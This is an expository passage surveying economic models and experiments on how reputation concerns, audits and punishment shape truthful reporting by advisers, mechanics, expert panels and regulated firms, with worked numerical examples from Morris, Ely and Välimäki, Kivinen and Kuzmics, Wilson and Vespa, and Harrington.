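Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist advising a policymaker. She is not racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she says what she thinks, the policymaker will be more likely to think she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, even though she cares only about good decisions. A policymaker who understands this cannot rely on her recommendation even when it is sincere.

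In the model, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An adviser sees a fallible signal of the state and reports 0 or 1. The decision-maker then chooses a number, and her best choice is the probability that the state is 1. An unbiased adviser shares her aims, while a biased one wants the number to be as high as possible. Everyone then learns the state, and the same two people play a second and final round with a new state. The unbiased adviser cares about his reputation only because he wants her to listen in that round.

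Suppose that half of advisers are unbiased, that signals are right 75 per cent of the time, and that biased advisers care equally about both rounds. If unbiased advisers tell the truth, biased ones always report 1, so a report of 0 proves that an adviser is unbiased. A report of 1 lowers the probability that he is unbiased from 0.5 to 0.43 if it turns out to be right, and to 0.20 if wrong. Morris proves that in every equilibrium in which reports carry information, a report of 1 damages the adviser's reputation even when it is correct.

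An unbiased adviser whose signal is 1 thinks the best number is 0.75. The decision-maker will choose 0.58 if he tells the truth and 0.25 if he lies. Measured by the squared distance between her choice and the state, the lie adds 0.22 to the expected loss in the first round, but the better reputation it brings reduces the expected loss in the second by about 0.019. The lie is therefore worthwhile if the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. A greater concern for the future favours the lie here, although it always favoured the truth in the deterrence condition.

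Misreporting can make further misreporting more attractive. Suppose unbiased advisers with a signal of 1 start to report 0 half the time. A report of 0 is now weaker evidence about the state, so the decision-maker responds to it less, and an adviser loses only 0.07 in the first round by falsely reporting 0. A report of 1 harms an adviser's reputation more than before because fewer unbiased advisers make it. Biased advisers then want to report 0 as well, since a report of 1 would raise the first decision by 0.13 but lower the second by more than 0.2. Morris proves that if the second round matters enough to the unbiased adviser, every equilibrium has babbling in the first. A longer relationship does not necessarily help. In one of his examples with an unlimited number of rounds, even an extremely patient unbiased adviser will not always tell the truth.

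To see whether a record helps the decision-maker, Morris compares the model with one in which a different decision-maker, who has not seen the first round, takes over in the second. A record has two benefits: biased advisers may moderate their advice, and the decision-maker learns something about the adviser. Its drawback is that unbiased advisers may lie. Either the benefits or the drawback can be larger, but both benefits disappear if first-round advice becomes babbling, which conveys no information.

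These results depend on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser leans. If bad advisers wanted the opposite of what was best for the decision-maker, like the hostile sender in Sobel's model, telling the truth would never make an adviser look biased, and unbiased advisers could always do so in equilibrium. An aversion to lying also helps keep reports honest, because it does not weaken as the decision-maker listens less, while Morris's adviser loses less by falsely reporting 0.

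### The mechanic who avoids necessary repairs

Morris's decision-maker has to listen to the adviser in both rounds. The damage can be greater if readers can refuse to deal with the agent. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, construct a model in which an agent's wish to look good destroys the entire value of the relationship. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, presents it as a game between a car mechanic and a succession of one-time customers. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A well-meaning mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, while a crooked one replaces every engine. Later customers can see which repairs he made, but not whether the cars needed them.

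Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. Customers initially think there is a 5 per cent chance that the mechanic is crooked. If they expect a well-meaning mechanic to be truthful, each new engine doubles the odds that he is crooked, since a truthful mechanic would replace only half the engines. Customers stay away once they think the probability that he is crooked is above two thirds, which takes six new engines in a row.

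Suppose a well-meaning mechanic has replaced five engines in a row, all of which needed replacing, and his next customer needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains 1 and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he is not a crook, and can expect to gain 1 from every later customer. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 9, so the wrong repair leaves him better off by 6. He does better with the wrong repair at any discount factor above 0.75.

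The sixth customer can predict this. A well-meaning mechanic would give her a tune-up and a crooked one a new engine, whatever her car needed. She would lose 0.5 on average either way, so she stays away. Five new engines are then enough to end the business, so after four a well-meaning mechanic would do a needless tune-up to avoid a fifth, and the fifth customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so even the first does not hire him. If customers could not see past repairs, a well-meaning mechanic would have no reason to make the wrong ones, and everybody would hire him.

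This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be well-meaning. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption customers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

In Levine and Fudenberg's argument, a truthful agent could win over distrustful readers because they kept seeing its reports. A mechanic without customers cannot do this, because his record stops growing. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify this as a central feature of games with a bad reputation effect. Another is that anything the agent can do to attract customers might also look like the conduct of a bad agent. This would not hold if the mechanic could publicly give away money, because he could then show that he was not a crook without making a wrong repair.

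A large enough share of mechanics who are honest by nature would also solve the problem. In the example, customers would always come if more than a third of mechanics were honest by nature. But if these mechanics and crooked ones are both rare, the solution works only if the honest kind is vastly more common. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can also avoid the losses if customers, like the mechanic, have a long-run stake in the relationship.

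### Do people behave this way?

Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues (2019), in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, tested a similar situation in the laboratory. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed a major or a minor repair. Buyers knew only that most needed a minor one, and never found out whether they had received the right repair. The major repair always paid the seller more, so a seller who made a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one left both of them with less money. Sellers made this harmful choice 34 per cent of the time when buyers could identify them and then share money with them, but 4 per cent of the time when buyers could identify them but not reward them. The prospect of material gain seems to have mattered much more than the wish to look good.

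Other laboratory results are mixed. Soraperra and colleagues cite an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh (2017) in which even unbiased experts lied when there was uncertainty about their bias. They also cite Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), who followed the mechanic model more closely, with repeated play, and found no significant effect of reputation in either direction. Soraperra and colleagues say their own simpler design made it easier for participants to see how bad behaviour could build a good image.

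Outside the laboratory, customers sometimes reward favourable reports. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that motorists were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand also responded to a firm's failure rate across all its customers, so an inspector who correctly fails many dirty cars would tend to lose business. These figures measure the incentive to pass cars, but not the number of false passes.

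### A reputation for being well informed

Readers may also use the record to judge how much an agent knows, and this can distort reports even if nobody doubts the agent's motives. Wolitzky gives an example based on work by Scharfstein and Stein (1990) on financial advisers. In it, asset A is the right purchase with probability 0.9 and asset B with probability 0.1. Half of advisers are smart and always receive the right signal, while the others receive it 60 per cent of the time. No adviser knows which kind he is. If they all reported their signals honestly, 61 per cent of those who recommended A would be smart, but only 19 per cent of those who recommended B. An adviser who wants to look smart therefore recommends A even if his signal was B.

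He would recommend A even if the outcome always became public. After a signal in favour of B, he still thinks that A is right with probability 0.69, because B is rare and his signal may be wrong. A correct recommendation raises the probability that he is smart to 0.63 and an incorrect one lowers it to zero, so A is the safer choice. Recommending A may be reasonable on its own, but it hides his signal from anyone who wants to combine several advisers' opinions. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) cites Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) for the more general result that career concerns distort advice even when the truth comes out later.

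Morris's adviser avoids saying what biased people say, while an expert who wants to look well informed leans towards what listeners already expect. Proof that they were unbiased would remove the adviser's reason to misreport, but not the expert's.

### Publishing a panel's conflicts of interest

Lukyanov and Salakhov study experts who want to appear able but also have a leaning, such as a financial tie to one side. Each expert receives fallible evidence about a yes-or-no question and is privately worse off for reporting against their leaning. The experts file sealed reports under their own names. An auditor who knows their leanings then follows a rule announced in advance. The auditor publishes nothing about the leanings under secrecy, names each expert's leaning under attribution, and gives only the number of experts who lean each way under composition disclosure. The truth comes out later,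 and readers revise their beliefs about each expert's ability.

In a large panel where almost everyone reports in line with their leaning, the reputational reward for following contrary evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under attribution, and five times as large under composition disclosure. The reward is smallest under attribution because attribution supplies an excuse. If readers know that an expert had a tie to the sponsor, they learn little about her ability from a mistaken report in the sponsor's favour. Composition disclosure gives no individual expert that excuse, but it lets readers compare the reports with the known balance of leanings, so an unexpected report affects how they interpret all the others.

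With three panel members, composition disclosure gives 58 per cent of the incentive under secrecy, compared with 25 per cent for attribution. Composition disclosure overtakes secrecy at ten members and reaches 120 per cent at fifty.

Lukyanov and Salakhov use a single number, κ, to determine when these incentives change behaviour. It combines the experts' concern for reputation, the spread of their reporting costs and the informativeness of their reports about ability. When κ lies between 0.8 and an upper limit that falls as the evidence gets better, every expert reports their leaning under secrecy or attribution. Composition disclosure also allows an equilibrium in which some experts follow contrary evidence, provided the panel is large enough. At κ = 0.9, the panel needs at least 18 members, and the evidence must be right less than about 66 per cent of the time on average. Readers learn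 more in that equilibrium, and they lose no information about the question by not seeing the names, since for any given reporting behaviour the count is as informative about the question as the full list of leanings.

The result covers only equilibria in which all experts use the same cost threshold. It also requires that experts file before they learn the count and that outsiders don't already know who leans which way. Uniform reporting remains an equilibrium under composition disclosure too. Lukyanov and Salakhov also find that if the truth never comes out, secrecy and attribution provide no reputational incentive to depart from one's leaning near the point where everyone follows theirs. In large panels, composition disclosure still provides about three quarters of the incentive that secrecy provides when the truth does come out, but they do not show that this is enough to produce an informative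 equilibrium.

### Auditing what the agent knew

In Morris's model, everyone learns the true state after each report, yet unbiased advisers still lie. Learning the state does not reveal what the adviser knew. A report of 1 when the state is 0 may be a lie or an honest mistake, and a correct report may be a lucky lie. Morris points out that truth-telling becomes possible if the adviser has perfect information, since any mismatch then proves a lie, or if the adviser can prove afterwards which signal he saw. In the perfect-information case, caring more about the future supports honesty again.

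Even occasional audits of this kind help. Suppose that in the earlier numerical example an auditor sometimes uncovers the adviser's signal, and that the decision-maker treats anyone who misreported it as biased. If the auditor uncovers the signal for one report in five, the unbiased adviser gains from a false 0 only if the second decision matters nearly 20 times as much as the first, compared with 12 times without audits. If the auditor uncovers it for more than about 52 per cent of reports, the adviser never gains from lying.

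For the mechanic, the equivalent is an inspector who examines the old engines and records only those that did not need replacing. A truthful mechanic would never get an entry, however many broken engines he saw. Customers could hire a mechanic until an entry appeared, and a crook would eventually get one. Ely and colleagues prove more generally that if some conduct attracts customers and never produces the bad signal, and bad agents are rare enough, a patient, well-meaning agent can do almost as well as if there were no bad agents.

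But the ledger has to leave out the other repairs. Suppose the inspector checks one engine in five, and customers can see every repair but not which ones the inspector checked. Each engine replacement without a ledger entry then multiplies the odds that the mechanic is crooked by 1.8 instead of 2, so customers leave after seven replacements in a row instead of six. The well-meaning mechanic still has a reason to avoid necessary replacements, so customers may be better off with a ledger that shows them less.

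The same temptation returns when the record can contain false entries. If the inspector sometimes mistakes a worn-out engine for a sound one, the only sure way for a mechanic to avoid an entry is never to replace an engine.

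## Whether the deceived party will carry out the punishment

A customer who avoids a crooked mechanic protects herself, but punishing a liar can also hurt the person he deceived. Suppose a politician relies on one senior official for information and catches him lying. If she ignores him from then on, she has to make decisions without the facts that only he knows, so she may prefer to forgive him. If he expects her to, he expects to lose nothing from an entry in his record, and D in the deterrence condition is zero.

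### Fool me once

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study a relationship of this kind. A sender and a receiver face a new decision in each of infinitely many rounds. Only the sender knows the state of the world when the receiver has to act, but the receiver learns it afterwards, so she detects every lie. She cannot replace the sender or get the information elsewhere. An obvious strategy for her is to believe him until he lies and then ignore him forever, as in the grim trigger.

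This strategy is subgame perfect, which means that whatever has happened so far, neither party can gain by changing only their own plan for the rest of the game. The threat to babble after a lie is credible if each party can only change plans alone, because babbling is an equilibrium. But the parties can also talk to each other, and after a lie both would be better off agreeing to return to honest reports and trust. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare the receiver to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but does not really want to carry out the threat. A sender who foresees the reconciliation can lie, make up with the receiver and lie again.

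Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria that are weakly renegotiation-proof, a condition they take from Farrell and Maskin (1989). An equilibrium specifies a plan for the rest of the game after every possible history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these plans is better for both parties than another. "Fool me once" fails because the plan for a clean record is better for both than the plan for a marked one. Babbling in every round, whatever the history, satisfies the condition because the equilibrium contains no better plan. Some theorists consider the condition too weak because it allows equilibria like this one, but few dispute that an agreement must satisfy it to survive renegotiation.

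If the parties are patient, the condition requires the receiver to earn at least as much while punishing the sender as she does in normal play. During the punishment, the sender must earn less than in normal play, even with his most profitable response. If the receiver breaks the agreement, the same requirements apply with the roles reversed.

### An example with three phases

Kivinen and Kuzmics's simplest game has the same incentives as Pei's advice game, but the same receiver plays every round. The state is low or high. The receiver earns 1 if her action matches the state and 0 otherwise, while the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver takes the high action. Suppose the state is low with probability two thirds.

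| State | Receiver takes the low action | Receiver takes the high action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sender 0, receiver 1 | Sender 1, receiver 0 |
| High | Sender 0, receiver 0 | Sender 1, receiver 1 |

Under babbling, the receiver always takes the low action, so her payoff averages 2/3 per round and the sender gets nothing. If the sender tells the truth and she believes him, her payoff averages 1 and his averages 1/3. So when "fool me once" leads to babbling, each of them loses 1/3 per round.

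No milder punishment can sustain this fully honest arrangement. The receiver earns 1 in normal play, so she must also earn 1 while she punishes the sender. She can do that only if he tells the truth and she believes every report. But if she believes every report, he can report a high state in every round and earn 1, three times what he earns by telling the truth.

An arrangement that gives the sender more can survive. In the version below, both parties have a discount factor of 0.9. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that each party chooses a rule for the round before the state is known, and that the other party can see that rule afterwards.

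In normal play, the sender tells the truth. The receiver takes the high action after every high report and, as a concession to the sender, after 30 per cent of low reports. The sender's average payoff is 0.53 and the receiver's is 0.8.

If the sender breaks the agreement, the receiver punishes him for two rounds. He must still tell the truth, but she takes the low action after every low report and after 60 per cent of high reports. She again averages 0.8, so she gains nothing by forgiving him early. He averages 0.13, or 0.4 if he reports high in every round. Any further breach starts the two rounds again.

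If the receiver breaks the agreement, for example by refusing the concession or not fully punishing a liar, the sender punishes her for one round. He reports a high state whatever he sees, and she is supposed to take the high action. He earns 1 and she averages 1/3. She could earn 2/3 by taking the low action, but that would restart the punishment.

The sender could gain 0.47 in a round of normal play by always claiming a high state. He would then lose 0.4 in each of the two rounds of punishment, a total of 0.68 after discounting, so he tells the truth. The receiver could gain 0.2 by refusing the concession, but she would lose 0.42 in the next round. Both also do best by going along with the punishments.

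The receiver's concession in normal play makes the punishment credible. She gives up 0.2 per round by sometimes taking the high action in the low state. During the punishment, she stops doing this and instead gives up the same 0.2 by sometimes refusing the high action in the high state. She can therefore hurt the sender without being worse off than usual. If she conceded less in normal play, she would only be willing to carry out a milder punishment.

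| Share of low reports after which the receiver takes the high action | Receiver's average in normal play | Sender's average in normal play | Most the sender can earn under the harshest credible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The punishment works only if the last figure is below the sender's average in normal play, which requires a concession after more than 25 per cent of low reports. The receiver can therefore get close to 5/6 but no more, which gives her half of what she could gain from honest advice. Her share of the gain depends on how often the parties' interests conflict. She can keep up to about 67 per cent of the gain if the low state has a probability of one half, but only 18 per cent if the probability is 0.9.

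The same payoffs can come from an arrangement that looks much worse in a ledger. The sender could report 30 per cent of low states as high, with the receiver acting on every report, instead of telling the truth and receiving a concession. Kivinen and Kuzmics describe the receiver as "pretending" to believe him. An auditor would record a lie in one round out of five, but both parties would regard those lies as part of the agreement and nobody would punish them. Such entries are little help in predicting whether the sender would lie more often than agreed.

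### The general theorem and an exception

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the problem extends beyond this example to a large class of games. In any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium of these games, the receiver's payoff falls short of what she would get from complete honesty by at least a fixed amount. That amount depends on the game, but it does not shrink to zero as the parties become more patient. In the deterrence condition, by contrast, enough patience makes up for a small D.

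The theorem assumes that payoffs vary continuously with the action and the state, and that the sender has enough messages to describe every state. The receiver must have exactly one best action in each state, and that action must differ from state to state. The sender and receiver must also have some conflict of interest, meaning that with positive probability the sender would prefer an action that the receiver would take in some other state, because otherwise no punishment would be needed to keep the sender honest.

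The proof extends the argument from the example. Suppose the receiver got almost her best possible payoff in normal play. She would have to get almost as much while punishing the sender, so she would still have to act on nearly everything he told her. He could then earn more by lying during the punishment than by being honest in normal play.

The assumption of a single best action matters because it rules out punishments that do the receiver no harm. In another of Kivinen and Kuzmics's examples, the receiver has two equally good actions in each state, and one of them can be very harmful to the sender. She can switch to the harmful actions after a lie without losing anything. Complete honesty then survives renegotiation without any concession.

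Kivinen and Kuzmics also assume that the parties can see each other's full strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. The main theorem still holds if the parties see only the state, the message and the action. The three-phase example then needs some adjustment, because nobody can verify from one action that the receiver randomized in the right proportions. The example holds approximately if the parties do not renegotiate for very small gains.

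When the receiver chooses from a range of actions, her best punishment is to limit what she believes rather than to disbelieve everything. In a version of a model by Crawford and Sobel, the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action to match the state, and the sender wants an action that is higher by a fixed amount, b. In normal play, he tells the truth and she adds a fraction of b, always less than half, to the number he reports. To punish him, she acts on reports below a cap and treats any higher report as if it were at the cap. She still gets most of the information, and he can no longer gain by exaggerating beyond the cap.

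In this model, a larger bias b increases the receiver's loss, measured by the squared distance between her action and the state. In the best arrangement, this loss approaches 0.017 as b grows without bound, compared with 0.083 under babbling. She can therefore keep about 80 per cent of the value of the information even when the sender is extremely biased. In a third model, in which the sender simply wants the highest possible action, she has to concede more when the state is more volatile, because she then loses more information by punishing him.

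### Near-complete honesty without audits

Margaria and Smolin (2018) reach a more optimistic conclusion about repeated communication. In *Dynamic communication with biased senders*, they prove a folk theorem for senders whose payoffs depend only on the receiver's actions. If the parties are patient enough, the receiver can make fully informed decisions in almost every period, even though she never learns whether past reports were true and so cannot keep a record of lies.

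In their method, the receiver keeps track of the benefits the sender has received. In the binary example, an honest sender would get the high action a third of the time. The receiver acts on every report for a long stretch, then compares the sender's accumulated payoff with a target of one third per round. If he has received more than that, she ignores his messages and takes the low action more often until the total is back on target. If he has received less, she takes the high action more often. Because nothing he says can change his total, he gains nothing by lying and is willing to tell the truth, though he has no reason to prefer it. As the parties become more patient, random fluctuations average out over longer stretches, and the corrections take up a smaller share of the time.

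Margaria and Smolin give the example of a planner who allocates a resource to one of two regions in each period. Each region's representative wants the resource and knows how much good it would do there. The planner guarantees each region a fixed share over time, so the representatives gain nothing by exaggerating. The method fails if the good the resource would do never changes, because there are no good and bad periods to average out. It can also fail if a representative cares even slightly about how much good the resource would do. He would then no longer be indifferent between his messages, and the best one for him could be far from the truth.

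*On the value of repetition for communication games* (Meng, 2021) allows more general preferences, with a new, independent state each period. Meng finds which payoffs a long-lived principal and agent can reach as their discount factor approaches 1, and how quickly they approach the best ones. Kivinen and Kuzmics describe the setting as essentially the same as theirs and the result as another folk theorem.

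Neither of these theorems requires the agreement to survive renegotiation. In Margaria and Smolin's construction, the receiver may be tempted to skip the corrections, but the threat of permanent babbling stops her. In the binary example, babbling is worse for both parties than returning to the arrangement, so they would have the same reason to abandon the threat as after a lie in "fool me once". The theorems show what the parties could achieve if they could count on each other to carry out such threats.

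### Receivers who can leave

A receiver may be able to punish a lying sender by replacing him. She loses nothing by this if the switch is free and the new sender is equally well informed and honest, much as she loses nothing by choosing among the equally good actions in Kivinen and Kuzmics's exception. If the replacement is worse, the threat is not always credible. Suppose that a new official would bring the politician an average of 0.9 in the binary example. She can credibly threaten to dismiss the present one as long as she gets no more than 0.9 with him. If he were completely honest and she conceded nothing, she would get 1, and would rather forgive him than replace him.

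A receiver can also depend less on any one sender by consulting several at once. Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested this in a laboratory game with several senders and a decision with more than one dimension. In theory, the receiver could have learned everything by combining their messages. Senders did reveal everything in particular settings, but they usually passed on only part of the information.

A receiver who meets the sender only once, as in Pei's game, has no relationship to protect, so she loses nothing by ignoring a marked sender who babbles. He could promise to tell her the truth, but he would gain by breaking the promise unless later receivers punished him, and they are not there to agree to that. She also would not grant a concession after an honest low report, since the low action is better for her. She might still tolerate some lying. If the sender reported 30 per cent of low states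 as high, a high report would be true 62.5 per cent of the time, and she would do best to act on it.

### An experiment with ongoing pairs

In laboratory games where people meet only once, senders typically reveal more than theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, found that senders reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that a continuing relationship mostly did not make senders more honest than they were in one-time meetings.

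In the experiment, a project was good or bad with equal probability. The sender knew which and recommended investing or not investing. The receiver then invested fully, partially or not at all, and learned the truth at the end of the round. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so the discount factor was 0.75. If we set the highest payoff to 1, the sender earned 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from no investment. The receiver earned 1 for investing fully in a good project or not at all in a bad one, 0 for investing fully in a bad project or not at all in a good one, and 2/3 for investing partially in either. Without information about the project, her best choice was to invest partially.

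The deterrence condition shows why the division of the gains mattered. Suppose the receiver fully follows the sender's honest advice, and any lie leads to permanent babbling. The sender gains 1 by calling a bad project good. He earns 1/2 per round from honesty and 1/3 from babbling, so after a lie he loses 1/6 in each later round, or 0.5 in total. He therefore lies, although the receiver is certain to find out. If she instead invests partially when he reports a bad project, a payment for honesty that Wilson and Vespa call an information rent, his gain from a lie falls to 2/3 and his total loss rises to 1, so he tells the truth. The receiver then averages 5/6 per round, compared with 2/3 under babbling. If she withheld the rent, she would gain 1/3 but lose 0.5 in later rounds.

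In the Partners treatment, the same two people stayed together for the whole relationship. In Strangers, participants changed partners after every round. The other treatments were variations on Partners. In one, receivers could also see what the sender would have said in the other state. In another, receivers could pay the sender directly. In a third, the pairs played twelve relationships as in Partners and could then chat before each of the last eight. Wilson and Vespa give the following figures for the last eight relationships.

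| | Partners | Sender's full plan visible | Direct payments | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a bad project truthfully | 26% | 32% | 57% | 80% |
| Full investment after a recommendation to invest | 25% | 30% | 47% | 83% |
| Partial investment after a recommendation not to invest | 39% | 38% | 12% | 73% |
| Full investment when the project was good | 28% | 35% | 52% | 86% |

Senders in Partners lied about 74 per cent of bad projects. When they recommended investing, the project was good only 57 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent receivers already knew. Full investment was worthwhile only if that figure reached 67 per cent, so most receivers sensibly invested partially. Wilson and Vespa conclude that the majority were playing the babbling equilibrium. Senders in Strangers lied about roughly 83 per cent of bad projects, but the difference from Partners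 was not statistically significant.

Receivers took their partner's past reports into account. In Partners, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation to invest if the previous report had been true, compared with about 5 points in Strangers. Among senders in Strangers who faced a bad project in the first round, those who lied earned 73 per cent more over the whole relationship than those who told the truth. In Partners, they earned only 4 per cent more, a difference well within the margin of error. Senders chose for themselves whether to lie, so these comparisons may partly reflect other differences between those who lied and those who didn't. But they suggest that receivers' reactions removed most of the advantage of lying without making honesty clearly more profitable.

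Showing receivers the sender's full plan made little difference, so a lack of evidence about senders does not seem to have been the main problem. Direct payments, which let receivers reward honesty about a bad project without investing in it, helped more. Receivers usually invested nothing in such cases.

Chat had by far the largest effect. Before it became available, the pairs in that treatment behaved much like those in Partners. Two coders read 180 of the conversations. Where they agreed, 77 per cent of conversations mentioned the information-rent strategy, and only 7 per cent mentioned the strategy that gives the receiver the whole benefit of honesty. Pairs that discussed the information rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good project, though they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Wilson and Vespa attribute the poor results without chat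 to a failure to coordinate on how to share the gains.

Only 7 per cent of the conversations about the information rent included a clear statement that breaking the agreement would have consequences. In the strategy as Wilson and Vespa define it, the receiver invests partially forever after any breach. This leaves both parties worse off than the agreement did, so the strategy is not renegotiation-proof. But the pairs could chat only before a relationship began, so they could not negotiate a return to the agreement after a lie. The threat may therefore have been more believable than it would be between a politician and an official who meet every day.

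## Audits and penalties that depend on past misreports

An auditor who follows a fixed rule avoids the problem of the politician who would rather forgive her official, because the rule can prescribe closer checks or higher fines for anyone with a misreport on record, whatever the deceived party would prefer. Landsberger and Meilijson applied this idea to income tax evasion in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system* (1982). Greenberg proposed a tax scheme with three groups of taxpayers in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), and Harrington proposed a scheme with two groups of polluting firms in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988).

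*Regulatory dealing* summarizes the puzzle Harrington wanted to explain. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. His answer was that a firm may comply today to get easier treatment later.

### Two lists

The same scheme works for reports if we treat the gain from a lie as the cost of telling the truth. Suppose that a lie gains the agent 10, the fine for an exposed lie is 20, and the discount factor is 0.95. An auditor keeps a clean list and a watch list. It checks 5 per cent of the reports from agents on the clean list and moves any agent it catches lying to the watch list. It checks 30 per cent of the reports from agents on the watch list and moves an agent back to the clean list if its report passes the check. The auditor makes no mistakes.

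A listed agent that lies faces an expected fine of 6, so the lie earns it 4 on average. If only the present episode mattered, it would lie. But a lie also costs it the chance to get off the list. Let C be the value of being on the clean list and W the value of being on the watch list, for an agent that lies when clean and tells the truth when listed. If honesty earns 0, then

C = 9 + 0.95 × (0.95C + 0.05W)

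W = 0 + 0.95 × (0.30C + 0.70W).

The 9 is the gain from a clean agent's lie minus an expected fine of 1. The solution is C = 157.6 and W = 134.1, so a place on the clean list is worth 23.5 more than one on the watch list. An agent on the watch list tells the truth, because lying would gain it 4 but forfeit a 30 per cent chance of returning to the clean list, which is worth 0.95 × 0.30 × 23.5, or 6.7. A clean agent lies every time, since it gains 9 and the 5 per cent risk of losing its place is an expected loss of only 1.1.

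In each episode, 5 per cent of clean agents move to the watch list and 30 per cent of listed agents leave it. In the long run, one agent in seven is on the list, and the auditor checks 8.6 per cent of all reports. If it spread those checks evenly, the expected fine would be 1.7 and every agent would lie. To deter anyone with evenly spread checks, the auditor would have to check half of all reports. Economists call the extra honesty that the lists produce enforcement leverage.

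All of this honesty comes from agents with an entry. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, find it ironic that the "good guys" can cheat while the "bad guys" comply. A reader who believed clean agents and disbelieved listed ones would be wrong about every report. The scheme deters no first lies beyond those the small fine already deters. Agents that gain less than 1 by lying are honest on either list, and all others lie when clean.

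### The way off the list

If the watch list were permanent, a listed agent would have nothing left to lose and would lie for the average gain of 4. Audits would eventually catch every clean agent and add them to the list too. The auditor would then be checking 30 per cent of reports, all of them false.

Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, works out Harrington's model for firms with different costs and discount factors. Let x and y be the audit rates on the clean list and the watch list, F and G the fines on each, and u the chance that a listed agent returns to the clean list after passing an audit. Listed agents tell the truth as long as the gain from lying is below

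yG + d · y · u · (yG − xF) / (1 − d(1 − x)).

The first term is the expected fine, and the second is the leverage. In the example, the limit is 20.6, which is more than three times the expected fine and slightly more than the fine itself. The fine alone would not deter a lie that gains 20.3, even if the auditor checked every report, but the fine and the prospect of returning to the clean list would together deter it.

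The formula also implies that a lower fine for clean agents makes listed agents more honest, because it makes the clean list more attractive. With no fine for a first lie, the limit rises to 23.5, but clean agents with very small gains would start to lie.

Deterrence also depends on the agent's patience. At a gain of 10, a listed agent tells the truth only if its discount factor is at least 0.76. Cohen points out that firms in distress care less about the future and are therefore more likely to violate the rules.

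The auditor can keep agents honest for longer by making their return to the clean list less certain. If only 28 per cent of listed agents that pass an audit go back, 37 per cent of agents are on the watch list at any time, and they still tell the truth. At 25 per cent, however, the clean list is too hard to reach, so listed agents lie and never leave the watch list. The table compares this scheme with alternatives, all with a gain of 10, a fine of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95.

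| Scheme | Reports the auditor checks | Truthful reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same audit rate for everyone | 8.6% | 0% |
| Permanent watch list | 30% | 0% |
| Certain return after a passed audit | 8.6% | 14% |
| 28% chance of return after a passed audit | 14.3% | 37% |
| 25% chance of return after a passed audit | 30% | 0% |
| Fixed group of 17% of agents, with half their reports checked | 8.6% | 17% |
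| Random moves to the watch list, no checks on clean agents | 4.3% | 14% |

Auditing a fixed group requires no record of past misreports. The auditor picks some agents, checks slightly more than half of their reports and ignores everyone else. This produces more honesty than the original two lists for the same number of audits. With a 28 per cent chance of return, however, the lists do better, because auditing the same 14.3 per cent of all reports would keep a fixed group of only about 29 per cent of agents honest.

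The last row follows a scheme from Friesen (2001), *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*. In the original example, half of the audits go to clean agents, who lie anyway, so these audits do little except fill the watch list. Friesen's scheme puts agents on the list at random instead, so recorded lies play no part, and it needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. Listed agents are honest because they need a passed audit on their record to get off the list.

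These calculations assume that every agent gains the same amount by lying and that the auditor knows how much. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted: a reconsideration*, shows that Harrington's results need not hold if firms have different costs that the regulator cannot observe. The example suggests why. Agents who gain 1.5 by lying would be honest if the auditor checked 8.6 per cent of everyone's reports, but with two lists they lie whenever they are clean, because the audit rate for clean agents is only 5 per cent. Agents who gain 25 lie on both lists and never leave the watch list. If they made up a tenth of all agents, they would fill 44 per cent of its places.

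### Greenberg's third group

Greenberg's scheme sorts taxpayers into three groups based on their audit results. Everyone starts in the first group, and an audit that exposes a lie moves them to the second. There, passing an audit returns them to the first group, but another exposed lie moves them permanently to the third, where the tax authority audits every return. Greenberg shows that if taxpayers are patient enough, the authority can make evasion as rare as it likes within a given budget.

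Suppose the gain is still 10 and the fine 20, but the discount factor is 0.99. The auditor checks 15 per cent of reports in the first group and 5 per cent in the second. Agents in the first group lie, for an average gain of 7. In the second group, a lie would earn 9 on average. But an audit would send a liar to the third group, where lying is never profitable, and return an honest agent to the first, where its expected future gains are worth about 200. After discounting, a 5 per cent chance of that difference is worth 9.9, which is more than the 9 from lying, so the agent tells the truth.

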